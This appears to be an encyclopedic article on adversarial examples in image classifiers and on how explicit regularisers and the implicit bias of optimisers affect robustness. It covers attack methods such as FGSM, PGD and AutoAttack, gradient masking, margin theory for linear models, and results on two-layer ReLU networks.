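# Implicit and explicit regularisation as defences against adversarial examples in deep networks

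## Adversarial examples and the two kinds of regularisation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph. If someone shifts the value of every pixel in a carefully chosen direction, by an amount too small for a person to notice, a deep network (a function made of many layers of adjustable weights) that labelled the original correctly will often mislabel the altered copy with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues reported this effect in deep networks in 2013.

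Most attempts to make deep networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples involve regularisation, meaning any influence on training that favours some solutions over others that fit the training data about as well. Explicit regularisation is a penalty, constraint or inner maximisation that a designer adds to training. Implicit regularisation, also known as implicit bias, comes from the optimiser, the training schedule or the network's architecture, with no corresponding term in the objective. Most of the research concerns image classifiers and small changes to pixels, and its results may not carry over to other inputs or other kinds of change.

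### Classifiers, norms and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, it needs only a single score f(x), and its prediction is the sign of that score. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the true label. A common loss for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which shrinks towards zero as y·f(x) grows; cross-entropy extends it to many classes. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training set. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes, and the input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point on that boundary.

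A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel. An ℓ∞ limit therefore lets an attacker alter every pixel at once, as long as no pixel changes by more than the limit. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed under the chosen norm. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested most of their models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of a digital image. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a budget of 0.3.

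Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and perturbation budget, and it means little unless both are stated. A small norm is also only a rough measure of whether two images look the same to a person. For example, rotating a photograph slightly can move it a long way in ℓ2. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right set of perturbations depends on the application.

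### The distance to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, the input margin has an exact formula. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker wants to make that product as large as the budget allows. Define the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, as the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations of norm at most 1. Within a budget ε the score can then move by at most ε‖w‖\*, and some perturbation achieves that maximum. The attacker reaches the boundary when ε‖w‖\* equals |w·x + b|, which gives

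distance from x to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the best ℓ2 perturbation points along w. Against an ℓ∞ attacker the dual is the ℓ1 norm, because the best attack shifts every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and so changes the classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁. Against an ℓ1 attacker the dual is the ℓ∞ norm, because the best attack puts the whole perturbation on the pixel with the largest weight. A classifier can therefore have a wide margin in one norm and a narrow one in another. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) use this duality in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* to match optimisers with the attacks that their solutions resist.

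Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the ℓ∞ case to explain why images are so vulnerable to small perturbations. If the n weights have average magnitude m, the worst perturbation moves the score by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. At ε = 8/255, the score can move by about 96m, although no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights had magnitude m and a coin toss decided the sign of each change, the score would typically move by εm√n, or about 1.7m, which is about 55 times less.

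High dimension alone does not determine whether the attack succeeds, because the clean score is also a sum over all 3,072 pixels. Ignoring b, the clean score divided by ‖w‖₁ is the average evidence per pixel, weighted by the size of the weights, and the attack succeeds when that average is below ε. This can easily happen with an accurate classifier, because faint but consistent evidence from thousands of pixels adds up to a confident, correct answer. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after the worst-case perturbation with ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people.

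### Input gradient, input curvature and sharpness

Deep networks are not linear, but close to a given input x a smooth one behaves almost as if it were. Write L for the loss, g for its gradient with respect to the input and H for the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input (the input Hessian). Then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The input gradient g takes the place of w above, so an ℓ∞ attacker can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖₁. Input curvature, often summarised by the largest eigenvalue of H, describes how fast the gradient changes as the input moves, and so how far the linear estimate holds. A small gradient is weak evidence of robustness where curvature is high, because the loss may rise steeply a short distance from the input.

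Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which an attacker of this kind cannot change. Sharpness can vary while curvature with respect to the input stays the same. For example, in a network of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, multiplying one layer's incoming weights and biases by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the output unchanged for every input. Every margin, input gradient and input curvature therefore stays the same, but the sharpness is generally different. For this reason, Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, warns that it is often hard to tell what flatness in the weights implies about the function.

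In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) derive a bound by which training with a larger learning rate lowers input curvature as well as sharpness. The bound assumes, among other things, a smooth loss and training close to convergence. They study the stability of explanations of a model's predictions rather than robust accuracy.

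### Attacks and gradient masking

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, treats the loss as linear and moves the input x to x + ε·sign(g) in a single step. This gives the exact worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation for logistic regression, but only an approximation for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) improves on the approximation by taking many smaller steps. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and, if the perturbation exceeds the budget, projects it back to the nearest allowed point. PGD-10, for example, is PGD with 10 steps.

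Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They used PGD as the inner step of adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst perturbed inputs the attack finds.

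A weaker attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It then reached 75.23% accuracy against FGSM but only 12.11% against PGD. One successful perturbation proves that an input is vulnerable, but an attack can fail to find a perturbation that exists. Every robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

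The bound is loosest under gradient masking, where a defence leaves the attack without a useful gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. This can happen by accident. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant leaves its predictions unchanged, but makes the cross-entropy loss on correctly classified inputs so small that its gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD then has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model of this type whose accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss and 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

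Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, through operations with no usable derivative, randomness, or computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also list warning signs that suggest masking, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones, or robust accuracy staying above zero however large the perturbation budget.

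Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take these choices out of the defender's hands. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size;
- the same method on a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

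An input counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for over a fifth of the models. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The RobustBench leaderboard adopted AutoAttack as its standard measure, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counted more than 120 defences on the leaderboard. Robustness figures based on FGSM or a few PGD steps deserve much less trust, particularly for methods that change the scale of the scores or the smoothness of the loss.

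### Where implicit regularisation ends and explicit begins

Implicit regularisation can be viewed as a hidden penalty. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for a function R of the weights such that minimising the loss plus R gives the same network as the real procedure, which minimises the loss alone. They estimate R from the gap between the loss gradient and the updates the weights receive. Applied to early stopping (ending training before the loss has converged), the method recovers the quadratic penalty on the weights that theory predicts. However, Vardi describes a proof that for a single ReLU neuron trained with squared error, no non-trivial function of the weights captures the implicit regularisation exactly.

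Researchers also disagree about which methods are explicit and which are implicit. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) treat data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images, as explicit. In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König (2018) classify it as implicit, arguing that only techniques designed solely to limit a model's effective capacity should count as explicit. Prabhu and colleagues count even architectural changes, such as connections that skip layers, as explicit.

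| Technique | Hernández-García and König | Prabhu and colleagues | Rudoler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on weights | explicit | explicit | explicit |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training) | explicit | explicit | implicit |
| Data augmentation | implicit | explicit | not classified |
| Architecture | implicit (convolutional layers) | explicit (skip connections) | explicit (convolution's translation invariance) |
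| Adversarial training | implicit | explicit | not classified |
| Early stopping | not classified | implicit | implicit |

This work mostly addressed overfitting. For adversarial robustness, it helps to identify what a method explicitly constrains, since a constraint on the weights may affect the network's response to perturbed inputs only indirectly.

Weight decay adds a multiple of the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights to the loss, so it is explicit about weights. But its effect on a deep network depends heavily on how it changes training. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) calls it "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and credits it with strengthening the implicit regularisation of stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimiser, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Saether and colleagues report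 such an effect in a small fully connected network, where sharpness settled near 80, while a calculation that treats the penalty as static predicts about 100. Any robustness that results is implicit, because the penalty does not refer to perturbed inputs.

Ordinary data augmentation is an explicit regulariser for the transformations the designer picks, such as flips and crops, and an implicit one for everything else. In simple cases it is equivalent to a penalty. For a linear model with squared error, adding independent noise of variance σ² to every pixel raises the expected loss by exactly σ²‖w‖₂². But penalising the average effect of noise does little against an attacker who picks the worst perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, and its error on FGSM examples of the same size was still 86% to 90%, depending on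 the noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced a larger network's error on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training maximises the loss over the perturbation budget before minimising it over the weights, so it regularises explicitly against worst-case inputs, which random augmentation does not do.

Like adversarial training, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) contains an inner maximisation, but over small changes to the weights instead of the inputs. It explicitly penalises sensitivity to weight changes, so any adversarial robustness it produces is an implicit effect that depends on the uncertain link between sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs.

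Some layers are designed to have a bounded Lipschitz constant. If f has Lipschitz constant K, meaning that it magnifies a change in its input by at most a factor of K, then a perturbation of norm ε moves the score by at most Kε, and the input margin at x is at least |f(x)|/K. For a linear classifier, K is ‖w‖\*, and the bound on the margin is the distance formula again. Using such layers is explicit regularisation, even though it adds no term to the loss, because the designer limits how strongly the network can respond to changes in its input. Width, skip connections and convolution impose no such limit, so their effect on robustness is implicit.

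### Robust and non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues devised a simple data model that shows why ordinary training may produce a fragile classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Another n weak features are each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

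With n = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly about 51% of the time. The average of all n weak features has mean ηy and variance 1/n, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time, well above the strong feature's 95%. An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every feature by ε = 2η = 0.06 can change the mean of each weak feature to −ηy, and the averaging classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from ±1 to at worst ±0.94 and keeps its sign. The distance formula gives the same result. The averaging classifier has ‖w‖₁ = 1 and a typical score of magnitude 0.03, so its boundary is about 0.03 away, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature has a margin of exactly 1. The weak features are called non-robust because they are useful on clean data but an attacker can easily reverse their correlation with the label, while the strong feature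 is robust.

The model is an idealisation, since features in real images are not separate coordinates with known means, but there is evidence for the pattern. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that models restricted to non-robust features reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset where guessing would give 11%. On the same data, models with access to all features reached 88.55%, against 76.08% for models that relied mainly on robust ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the same contrast in its synthetic data, which has a few high-amplitude robust features and a larger number of weak non-robust ones.

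The data model also separates two possible sources of fragility, the loss and the optimiser. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) that minimises the clean loss over the whole distribution, with η at least 4/√n, has clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% at ε = 2η. Minimising the adversarial loss instead lowers clean accuracy to p but raises robust accuracy to the same level. The fragility in this case comes from the clean loss rather than the optimiser, and unlimited data would not remove it. With fewer training examples than features, however, many classifiers can fit the training set perfectly, some relying more on the strong feature and others on the weak ones, and the clean loss no longer determines which one is learned.

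## How the choice of optimiser sets robustness in linear models

When many linear classifiers fit the training set perfectly, the optimiser determines which one training approaches. For several simple optimisers, theory shows that training approaches the one whose decision boundary is farthest from the nearest training point, in a norm that depends on the optimiser. Implicit regularisation therefore gives the best robustness available on the training points in that norm, without more computation than ordinary training.

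### Robustness, margin and weight norm

Suppose the training set is linearly separable, meaning that some w and b give yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0 for every example i. By the distance formula, the smallest input margin in the training set is

γ(w, b) = minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖\*,

where ‖·‖\* is the dual of the attacker's norm. The following three problems then have the same solution, up to the scale of w and b:

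- find the classifier that keeps every training point correctly classified under the largest budget ε (the maximally robust classifier);
- among classifiers with ‖w‖\* ≤ 1, maximise the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) (the maximum-margin classifier);
- among classifiers with yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i, minimise ‖w‖\* (the minimum-norm classifier).

The first problem amounts to maximising γ(w, b), since γ(w, b) is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Multiplying w and b by the same positive constant changes neither γ nor any prediction, so we can choose the scale. Setting ‖w‖\* = 1 makes γ equal to the smallest score, which gives the second problem. Setting the smallest score to 1 makes γ equal to 1/‖w‖\*, which gives the third.

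Faghri and colleagues take this equivalence from the older field of robust optimisation. It is useful because it turns results about weight norms, which don't involve attackers, into results about robustness.

### Where steepest descent leads

Steepest descent in a given norm moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of movement, measured in that norm. In the ℓ2 norm this is ordinary gradient descent. In the ℓ1 norm it is coordinate descent, which at each step changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative. In the ℓ∞ norm it is sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, up or down.

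On separable data the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up an already correct classifier always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under gradient descent this direction converges to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier, from any starting point and at any sufficiently small learning rate. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, extended the result to steepest descent in any norm, using the exponential loss exp(−y·f(x)), which behaves like the logistic loss when y·f(x) is large.

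The argument is easiest to follow with infinitesimally small steps and b = 0. Let γ be the largest achievable margin, and let u be the classifier that achieves it, scaled so that ‖u‖\* = 1. Moving the weights along u raises every yᵢ(w·xᵢ) at a rate of at least γ, so it lowers the average exponential loss L at a rate of at least γL. Steepest descent in the norm ‖·‖\* lowers the loss at least as fast as that. After the weights have travelled a distance s, the loss is therefore at most L₀·exp(−γs), where L₀ is the initial loss. With N training examples, the worst-classified one has a loss of at most NL, so its score is at least γs − log(NL₀). Meanwhile the norm of the weights is at most s + ‖w₀‖\*, where w₀ is the starting point. Hence

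minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖\* ≥ (γs − log(NL₀)) / (s + ‖w₀‖\*),

and the right-hand side tends to γ as s grows. The starting point affects only the constants.

Leaving out the bias term b matters slightly. Adding a constant feature of 1 to every input restores it, but gradient descent then favours a small ‖w‖₂² + b² instead of a small ‖w‖₂². Soudry and colleagues point out that this can give a different classifier.

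### Which attacks each optimiser resists

The optimiser's norm applies to the weights, and the attacker's norm is its dual. Combining the two results, Faghri and colleagues conclude that gradient descent converges to the classifier most robust to ℓ2 attacks, sign gradient descent to the one most robust to ℓ1 attacks, and coordinate descent to the one most robust to ℓ∞ attacks. The pairing is easy to get backwards because the best ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier also follows the sign of a gradient, but that gradient is taken with respect to the input, not the weights.

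Consider a linear classifier with no bias term, trained on two points, (3, 1) with label +1 and (−3, −1) with label −1. Both points give y(w·x) = 3w₁ + w₂, so every gradient is a multiple of (3, 1). Starting from zero weights, gradient descent moves along (3, 1), coordinate descent changes only w₁, and sign descent changes both weights equally, so the direction of w stays the same after the first step for each optimiser.

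| Optimiser | Direction of w | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 3.33 | 3.16 | 2.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |

For example, w = (3, 1) gives a score of 10 at the first point. Dividing this score by the largest weight (3), the length of w (√10) and the sum of the weights (4) gives the three distances in its row. Each optimiser has the largest distance in its own column, and all three classifiers classify both unperturbed points correctly.

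The second feature explains the difference under ℓ∞ attack. Each unit of weight on it adds 1 to the clean score but lets an attacker subtract ε, so it lowers the score under attack once ε exceeds 1. Coordinate descent puts no weight on this feature, while sign descent weights it as heavily as the first. Spreading the weight works better against an ℓ1 attacker, who has to divide the budget between the features.

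Faghri and colleagues tested the predictions on synthetic data with 100 normally distributed features, labelled by a random linear rule. For each attack, the predicted optimiser came closest to the optimum. The gap between optimisers widened as the number of training examples fell from 100 to about three, because fewer examples leave more classifiers to choose from.

### Adam and mini-batches

Networks are rarely trained with any of these three methods in pure form. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so its updates often resemble sign descent. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) describes two seemingly conflicting results. Adam maximises the same margin as gradient descent if the analysis includes the small constant it adds to the divisor for numerical stability, but it behaves like sign descent in linear models if the constant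 is left out. Gradients vanish as the loss approaches zero, so the constant eventually dominates the divisor, but this may take longer than any real training run. The paper treats the version without the constant as arguably more realistic. If so, the solutions Adam reaches in linear models are poorly suited to the ℓ∞ attacks that most image benchmarks use. For AdaGrad, an older adaptive method, Gunasekar and colleagues show that the limit can depend on the starting point and the learning rate, so no single norm describes it.

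Computing each step from a small batch of examples can also change the limit. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent keeps its preference for the ℓ2 margin if the learning rate is small enough. Sign descent is more sensitive to batch size. With one example per step, the gradient of the exponential loss is −exp(−y(w·x))·yx, and taking its sign discards the factor that gives poorly classified examples more influence. Every example then has equal influence, and the nearest ones no longer determine the boundary. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) analyse this family of methods with steps of normalised size. Without momentum (averaging gradients over recent steps), they could guarantee convergence only for full batches, and they constructed a dataset on which smaller batches fail. Momentum brings the classifier close to the maximum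 margin. Variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient using an occasional full gradient, restores the full-batch limit exactly but converges more slowly.

### Reaching the same classifier explicitly

An explicit penalty on the weights can replace the optimiser's implicit bias. Faghri and colleagues use a 2004 theorem by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie on minimising the loss plus λ‖w‖\*. As λ shrinks towards zero, the direction of the solution converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which is also the maximally robust one. An ℓ1 penalty gives the same robustness to ℓ∞ attacks as coordinate descent, and an ℓ2 penalty matches gradient descent.

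For two directions with the same weight norm R, the one with the larger margin γ has an average exponential loss of at most exp(−γR). The one with the smaller margin γ′ has a loss of at least exp(−γ′R)/N over N examples, because its worst example alone contributes that much. The larger-margin direction therefore has the lower loss once R exceeds log(N)/(γ − γ′). With 1,000 examples and margins that differ by 0.1, this happens at R ≈ 69. A smaller λ allows a larger R, so every direction with less than the maximum margin eventually has a higher loss than the maximum-margin direction. At a fixed λ, the weights stay finite, examples far from the boundary still influence the solution, and the result is generally not the maximum-margin classifier.

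Adversarial training with a fixed ε, by contrast, need not find the most robust classifier. For a linear model the inner maximisation has an exact solution, and the exponential loss on example i becomes exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + ε‖w‖\*). Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, show that the outcome depends on how ε compares with the largest achievable margin γ:

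- If ε is below γ, the adversarial loss can be brought arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it. Any direction whose margin exceeds ε will do, so the objective does not single out the best one.
- If ε is above γ, no linear classifier withstands the attack on every training point. The objective then has a single finite minimum, the same as that of ordinary training with a norm penalty whose coefficient is fixed by ε and does not vanish.

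In the two-point example, the best ℓ∞ margin is 3. At ε = 0.5, scaling up any of the three classifiers in the table drives the adversarial loss to zero. Feng and Paudice (2026) prove in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that, for logistic regression, gradient descent on this loss tends to a direction that depends on ε. In the example, that direction at ε = 0.5 is (5, 1), which has an ℓ∞ margin of 2.67. At ε = 4, the loss is lowest at w = 0, which does not classify either point.

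In the synthetic experiments of Faghri and colleagues, adversarial training found the maximally robust classifier when they supplied the optimal ε. A designer who doesn't know this value has to train several models to search for it. The penalty method only needs a sufficiently small λ, although numerical error limits how small λ can be.

### Linear convolutional networks

Architecture can change which norm gradient descent favours, even when it does not change the set of functions a network can represent. A linear network has several layers of weights but no non-linear units, so it still computes w·x for some overall w. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, also by Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), finds that with fully connected layers and a single output, gradient descent still tends to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier, whatever the depth, but with convolutional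 layers it favours classifiers that use few frequencies.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of pixel values as a sum of waves, with one coefficient for each frequency. Convolution multiplies these coefficients frequency by frequency, so where two layers have coefficients a and c, the overall classifier w has a coefficient of magnitude |a||c|. Gradient descent on the layers favours a small total of squared layer weights for a given margin. For a fixed product |a||c|, the sum |a|² + |c|² is smallest when the two magnitudes are equal, and it then equals 2|a||c|. Summed over frequencies, this minimum is twice the ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients of w. With L layers, it is L times the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes, each raised to the power 2/L, which favours sparsity more strongly as L grows. For more than two layers, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of this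 problem, which may not be its best solution.

By duality, a small ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients of w protects against perturbations whose largest Fourier coefficient is at most ε. Faghri and colleagues call these Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks and conclude that a two-layer linear convolutional network trained by gradient descent becomes maximally robust to them. Changing one of n pixels by c gives every frequency a coefficient of c/√n, while brightening the whole image by c gives one frequency a coefficient of c√n. The same limit ε therefore allows a much larger change to one pixel than to overall brightness.

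On the two training points above, gradient descent on the convolutional network tends to (1, 1), not (3, 1). The Fourier-ℓ∞ distance is 2.83 for (1, 1), compared with 2.36 for (3, 1) and 2.12 for (1, 0). Sign descent reaches the same classifier here because, with only two pixels, the ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients is √2 times the largest weight. With more pixels, minimising these two quantities generally gives different classifiers.

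The theorem assumes filters as wide as the input, whereas practical networks use small filters, pooling and non-linear units. Faghri and colleagues applied the attack to deep CIFAR-10 classifiers. At each step, the attack takes the Fourier transform of the input gradient, sets every coefficient to magnitude ε while keeping its phase, and transforms back. The leading defences on RobustBench had almost no accuracy at a Fourier budget of 20/255, a change that is still hard to see. Deep convolutional networks therefore have no comparable protection against the attack that linear convolutional networks resist best.

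### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee requires separable data. A linear classifier can fit any labels if the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, so separability is not guaranteed there. When no linear classifier separates the data, the logistic loss usually has a single finite minimum. Every optimiser that converges reaches that minimum, so the choice of optimiser does not affect robustness.

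The loss also affects which solution the optimiser approaches. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent can miss the maximum margin if the loss falls too slowly for well-classified examples. With squared error, even the limit of steepest descent can depend on the learning rate.

Convergence can be extremely slow. For gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, while the gap to the maximum margin generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. The two-point example illustrates this with the average exponential loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and a unit-length starting w at right angles to (3, 1), which puts both points on the boundary. The ℓ2 distance is 2.88 after 1,000 steps and 3.08 after a million. Reaching 3.15, just short of the limit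 of 3.16, takes more than 10¹⁵ steps, even though the gap in this example shrinks faster than usual, in proportion to 1/(log t)².

Gradient descent still gains most of the margin early in this example, and Vardi describes a proof that it gives much of the training set a sufficiently large margin long before it converges. Nacson and colleagues reduce the gap to about log(t)/√t for the exponential loss by taking larger steps as the gradient vanishes. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) review even faster methods for linear models in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, but warn that such large steps can overshoot or permanently switch off units in a ReLU network.

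The theorems cover only distances from training points to the boundary, and test points can lie much closer. Suppose there are 100 training inputs, each with 10,000 independent standard normal features and a label decided by a coin toss. The inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the maximum ℓ2 margin is about √(10,000/100) = 10. The classifier with this margin is maximally robust on the training set, but a new input lies only about 0.8 from its boundary on average, and the classifier labels it correctly half the time.

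The equivalence between margin and robustness depends on linearity, because the distance formula assumes that a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ at every input. In a non-linear network the change depends on the input, so a large score relative to the size of the weights does not ensure a large distance to the boundary. Faghri and colleagues recover a version of the equivalence for functions that are exactly linear around each training point, with the gradient of the score in place of w, but this version fails where the gradient changes quickly. On CIFAR-10, they also tested TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed inputs. Robustness fell as the penalty's coefficient shrank, the opposite of what happens in the linear case.

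## Why gradient descent finds fragile ReLU networks

In a linear model, gradient descent converges to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, which protects the training points as well as any linear classifier can. A network with a hidden layer of ReLU units can be far more robust than any linear classifier, because its decision boundary can bend around the training points. For several kinds of data, however, theorists have proved that gradient descent does not find these robust networks. It still favours a large margin, but one measured relative to the size of the weights, and a network can have a large margin of this kind while every training point lies close to the boundary.

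### The margin that gradient descent favours

A two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where hidden unit (neuron) j has incoming weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an outgoing weight vⱼ. The neuron is active on inputs where wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive. Call it a positive neuron if vⱼ > 0 and a negative one if vⱼ < 0, and write θ for all the weights and biases together.

A network is homogeneous if multiplying its parameters θ by any α > 0 multiplies the output by α^L, for some fixed L. Here L is 2, since doubling every parameter makes the score four times as large. Vardi notes that deeper ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, are also homogeneous as long as they have no skip connections and no biases after the first hidden layer. The theory therefore does not cover the residual networks common in image classification.

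The central theorem comes from Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020). It concerns gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Suppose the loss of a homogeneous ReLU network falls low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly. Then the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to a KKT point of this problem:

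minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i.

This is the minimum-norm problem from the linear case, with all the network's parameters θ in place of w. For a two-layer network, solving it is equivalent to maximising the parameter-space margin, minᵢ yᵢf(xᵢ)/‖θ‖².

A KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) point is the counterpart, for a problem with constraints, of a point where the gradient is zero. It satisfies every constraint, and θ equals a weighted sum of the gradients of yᵢf(xᵢ) with respect to θ. The coefficients λᵢ are never negative, and λᵢ is zero unless yᵢf(xᵢ) is exactly 1. For a two-layer network this gives

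wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on xᵢ, 0 if it is inactive, and between 0 and 1 exactly at the threshold. The weights of every neuron are therefore a combination of training inputs. The guarantee is weaker than in the linear case, because, as Vardi points out, a KKT point need not be even a local optimum.

A large parameter-space margin ensures some robustness. A perturbation δ changes the contribution of neuron j by at most |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖‖δ‖, which is no more than ½(vⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²)‖δ‖. Summing over all neurons shows that the score changes by at most ½‖θ‖²‖δ‖, so every training point is at least 2/‖θ‖² from the boundary. This bound covers the worst case, in which every neuron responds to the perturbation at once. When only one neuron responds, the true distance can be thousands of times larger, but minimising ‖θ‖² does not favour such a network.

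### A robust network that training misses

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) construct a network in which a different neuron responds to each training example. The inputs are d-dimensional vectors of length √d, and any two are nearly orthogonal. Each neuron's weight vector points towards its own example, and a negative bias keeps the neuron inactive on all the others.

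For exactly orthogonal inputs, the construction is wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d, bⱼ = −1 and vⱼ = yⱼ. The pre-activation of neuron j, wⱼ·x + bⱼ, is 2 − 1 = 1 on its own example and 0 − 1 = −1 on every other example. Since wⱼ has length 2/√d, changing either value by 1 takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2, so a shorter one cannot switch off the right neuron or switch on a wrong one. If the inputs are not exactly orthogonal, with inner products of up to rd for some r < 1, the general version of the construction still withstands perturbations of length (1 − r)√d/4.

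With d = 10,000, every input has length 100. The general guarantee then covers perturbations of length up to about 25, and the direct calculation for orthogonal inputs gives 50. Two orthogonal inputs of this length are about 141 apart, so if they have opposite labels, no classifier could protect both against perturbations longer than about 71.

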